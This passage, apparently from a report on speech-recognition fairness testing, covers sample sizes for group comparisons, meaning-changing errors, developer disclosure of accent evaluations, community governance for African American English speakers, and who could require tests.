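The formula gives 28 speakers per group for a one-sided test. Herron and colleagues report about 35, which fits a two-sided test, meaning a test for a gap in either direction. For that test z_α is 1.960, and the formula gives 35.3. They also call σ the "variance", but the formula squares it, so 0.15 has to be a standard deviation. If 0.15 were the variance, even the one-sided test would need 186 speakers per group.

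The higher figure is the safer choice for comparisons by age, because studies disagree on which age groups have more errors. Smaller gaps require many more people:

| Gap to detect | One-sided test | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 28 per group | 36 per group |
| 5 points | 112 per group | 142 per group |
| 2 points | 696 per group | 883 per group |

By the same formula, a two-sided test with five people per group, as in the study of home care patients in New York, could reliably detect only a gap of about 27 points or more. This estimate is optimistic because the formula assumes that testers already know the spread between speakers.

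Recording each person for longer gives a more precise error rate for that person but doesn't reduce the differences between people. The spread between people also varies by system and is probably smaller in accurate ones, so testers should estimate it in a pilot study instead of assuming 0.15. Comparing two versions of the same system usually takes fewer people, because testers can run the same recordings through both and most of the differences between speakers cancel out.

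### Errors that change the meaning

WER gives every word equal weight, so testers also need measures that pick out serious errors. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that a missing "not" can matter far more than a missing filler word. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) also cite transcripts that contain slurs or threats the speaker never said.

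Software can also score how close a transcript is to the reference in meaning, but this may add little to a comparison between groups. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* tested systems on people with dysarthria, whose muscle weakness makes their speech slurred or slow. It found a correlation of −0.95 between WER and one meaning score, BERTScore, so recordings with more wrong words almost always scored worse on meaning. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* adds that such scores are hard to interpret because the effect of an error depends on its context.

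Counts of particular kinds of error are easier to interpret. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) uses simple rules to sort errors in spoken questions into names, numbers, function words (grammatical words such as "the") and other content words. A wrong name can send a call to the wrong person, and a wrong number can change a dose. Function words matter too, since they include "be", "is" and "not". A test that ignored them would miss a system's change from "I be in my office" to "I'll be in my office".

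For AAE, testers can score dialect features directly. Mojarad and Tang did this for dropped consonants, which barely affected the WER of whole utterances. When a speaker leaves out "is" or "are" (a null copula), there is no word to check, so a tester would have to look for an added "is" or "are" and for errors on nearby words. Martin and Tang's test of habitual "be" is a good model because they accepted only transcripts that kept the habitual meaning.

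Testers also need to decide in advance whether spellings such as "tes" and "dat" count as errors. After an informal look at the transcripts, Mojarad and Tang suspect that wav2vec 2.0 produces these spellings more often than Kaldi or Whisper, so this decision could affect how the systems compare.

Teleki and colleagues also call for a hallucination rate and a separate rate for harmful hallucinations. They note that user groups want different things from a transcript. People who stutter have asked for control over whether transcripts keep their repetitions, but people with aphasia preferred the "cleanest" version. AAE speakers may also differ over verbs that the system adds, so developers could ask them before choosing a scoring rule.

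### Whether the request succeeds

Measures based on transcripts can't show whether people get what they asked for. Teleki and colleagues ask whether users can even tell a system with a 5% WER from one with 10%. They want researchers to study the consequences of errors in real use, as the 2023 experiment on voice assistants did for self-esteem, but their paper doesn't include such measurements.

Counting the attempts each request takes would show differences between groups that WER misses. Suppose two groups succeed on 80% of their first attempts. In one group, the failures come from passing noise, so each repetition also has an 80% chance of success, and 99% of requests succeed within three attempts. In the other group, the failures come from names that the system never recognizes, so the success rate stays at 80% however often people repeat themselves. A test could allow up to three attempts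 and record success on the first, success by the third, and the time each task takes. Without a limit, the average number of attempts would leave out everyone who gave up.

Testers need a working device to check whether an assistant stops listening before a slow speaker has finished, because complete recordings can't show this. For older people, and especially those with dementia, testers should report both the word error rate and the share of requests that the device cuts off.

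### What developers test now

Metzger and colleagues went through the technical reports for the 16 systems in their study and listed every dataset that the developers had used to test English. A dataset counted toward accent diversity if its creators had explicitly set out to include several accents:

| Model family | Developer | Evaluations that considered accents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | Mozilla | 2 of 6 |
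| WavLM | Microsoft | 0 of 1 |
| Whisper | OpenAI | 4 of 14 |
| MMS | Meta | 0 of 5 |
| OWSM | Carnegie Mellon University | 1 of 8 |
| SeamlessM4T | Meta | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen-Audio | Alibaba | 1 of 3 |
| Canary-Qwen | NVIDIA | 3 of 9 |
| Chirp 3 | Google | 1 of 9 |
| Omnilingual ASR | Meta | 0 of 5 |

The paper's text names three systems without any such evaluation, but its figures show four, including SeamlessM4T. The 12 evaluations exclude OpenAI's test of Whisper on CORAAL because CORAAL is not on the researchers' list of accent datasets. Adding it would raise the count to 13. That test is the only one of the 61 evaluations to use a collection devoted to African American English.

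Companies may run further tests that they don't publish, so the count measures disclosure better than effort. But it is generous to developers in including datasets with many accents, which reveal a gap only if the developer reports results for each accent separately. A single average over the whole dataset can hide the gap.

Metzger and colleagues compare benchmarks to the regression tests that programmers run to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Developers of a new model nearly always run this check for mainstream American English but often not for other varieties, which may help explain why some later systems in the study did much worse on neglected accents.

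Public rankings could encourage better testing, but the best-known one, the Open ASR Leaderboard, doesn't. It ranks models by their average WER over many datasets, and Teleki and colleagues object that this average may not match any real use. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (2025) instead ranks models by a single score that combines accuracy and fairness, so a slightly more accurate model can rank below one with more equal results. But readers can't tell from this score whether a model lost points for its errors or for gaps between groups. A table of error rates by group would be more useful to most readers.

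### Community governance

Tests also depend on who decides what counts as an error. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* examines 44 papers selected from 72: 31 from machine learning and language processing, 11 from research on how people use computers, and two from linguistics. The affected speakers did not define fairness or lead an audit in any of the 31 machine learning and language processing papers.

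Several of the 44 papers are about written language, including hate speech detection, so there is less evidence on speech recognition than the total suggests. The review also excluded reports by community organizations, which the reviewers acknowledge as a limitation. This matters because the paper is about community involvement, and one would expect to find examples of it in those reports.

The reviewers propose giving AAE speakers a role at six stages. Before technical work begins, speakers would help set the goals, identify possible harms and choose benchmarks. They would own the speech data and control its use. While developers train the model, speakers would help write the evaluation criteria. Community-led audits would test the system on several regional varieties of AAE and would be repeated as the dialect changes. At launch, the company would explain the system's limitations and give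 users a way to report errors and seek redress. Afterward, a permanent body such as a community advisory board would have real authority over updating, retraining and withdrawing the system.

The case for involving speakers in testing is strongest for questions that statistics can't settle, such as whether "they're almost alike" is an acceptable transcript of "they almost alike". The people whose words the system changes are better placed to judge this than its developers, and they may also know which names and expressions a test should include.

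The details of giving a board power over updates are harder to defend. An update can help AAE speakers and harm another group, and the proposal doesn't include a way to weigh the two. A few members also can't represent everyone who speaks a dialect that varies by region and generation, and older speakers could easily be left out. The reviewers concede that most participatory projects so far have been small pilots, often without lasting funding or a share in decisions. They haven't tested their own framework and ask others to do so. Howard University's ownership of its recordings puts one part of the framework into practice, but it gives the university control over the data, not over Google's products.

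### Who could require tests

Developers can act earliest, because they have each version before customers do. A company could test every new model on the same speakers as the old one, and delay the release if the error rate for any group rises by more than a set margin. It could also publish the results. According to the review, companies still carry out most audits internally, without outside checks.

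Hospitals, employers and courts can require tests before they buy a system. They already set other requirements. For example, Teleki and colleagues mention hospitals that want AI scribes to use correct medical terms and work with their records systems. These buyers could also ask for error rates by group. A large hospital could recruit 36 speakers per group and test the software on its own equipment. Small clinics couldn't do this alone, but several could share the cost and the results. Because suppliers often replace their models, contracts should also require them to announce each change and repeat the test.

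Regulators could require testing where the people affected neither choose the software nor see the transcript. The review cites researchers' proposals for community review panels or impact assessments in health care, education and policing, but these have no legal force. People harmed by an error can allege discrimination, as in the complaint about Intuit's video interviews, but this places the burden on individuals who may never see the transcript. A duty to publish error rates would apply before anyone was harmed.

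A regulator who set a maximum gap between groups' error rates would have to choose the measure carefully. If Black speakers' error rate could be at most twice that of white speakers, wav2vec 2.0 would pass, even though it gets 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong, and Qwen3-ASR would fail. If the limit were instead a difference of ten percentage points, Qwen3-ASR would pass and wav2vec 2.0 would fail. Setting a maximum error rate for every group, and publishing each group's results, would at least prevent a system from passing because its error rates are high for everyone.
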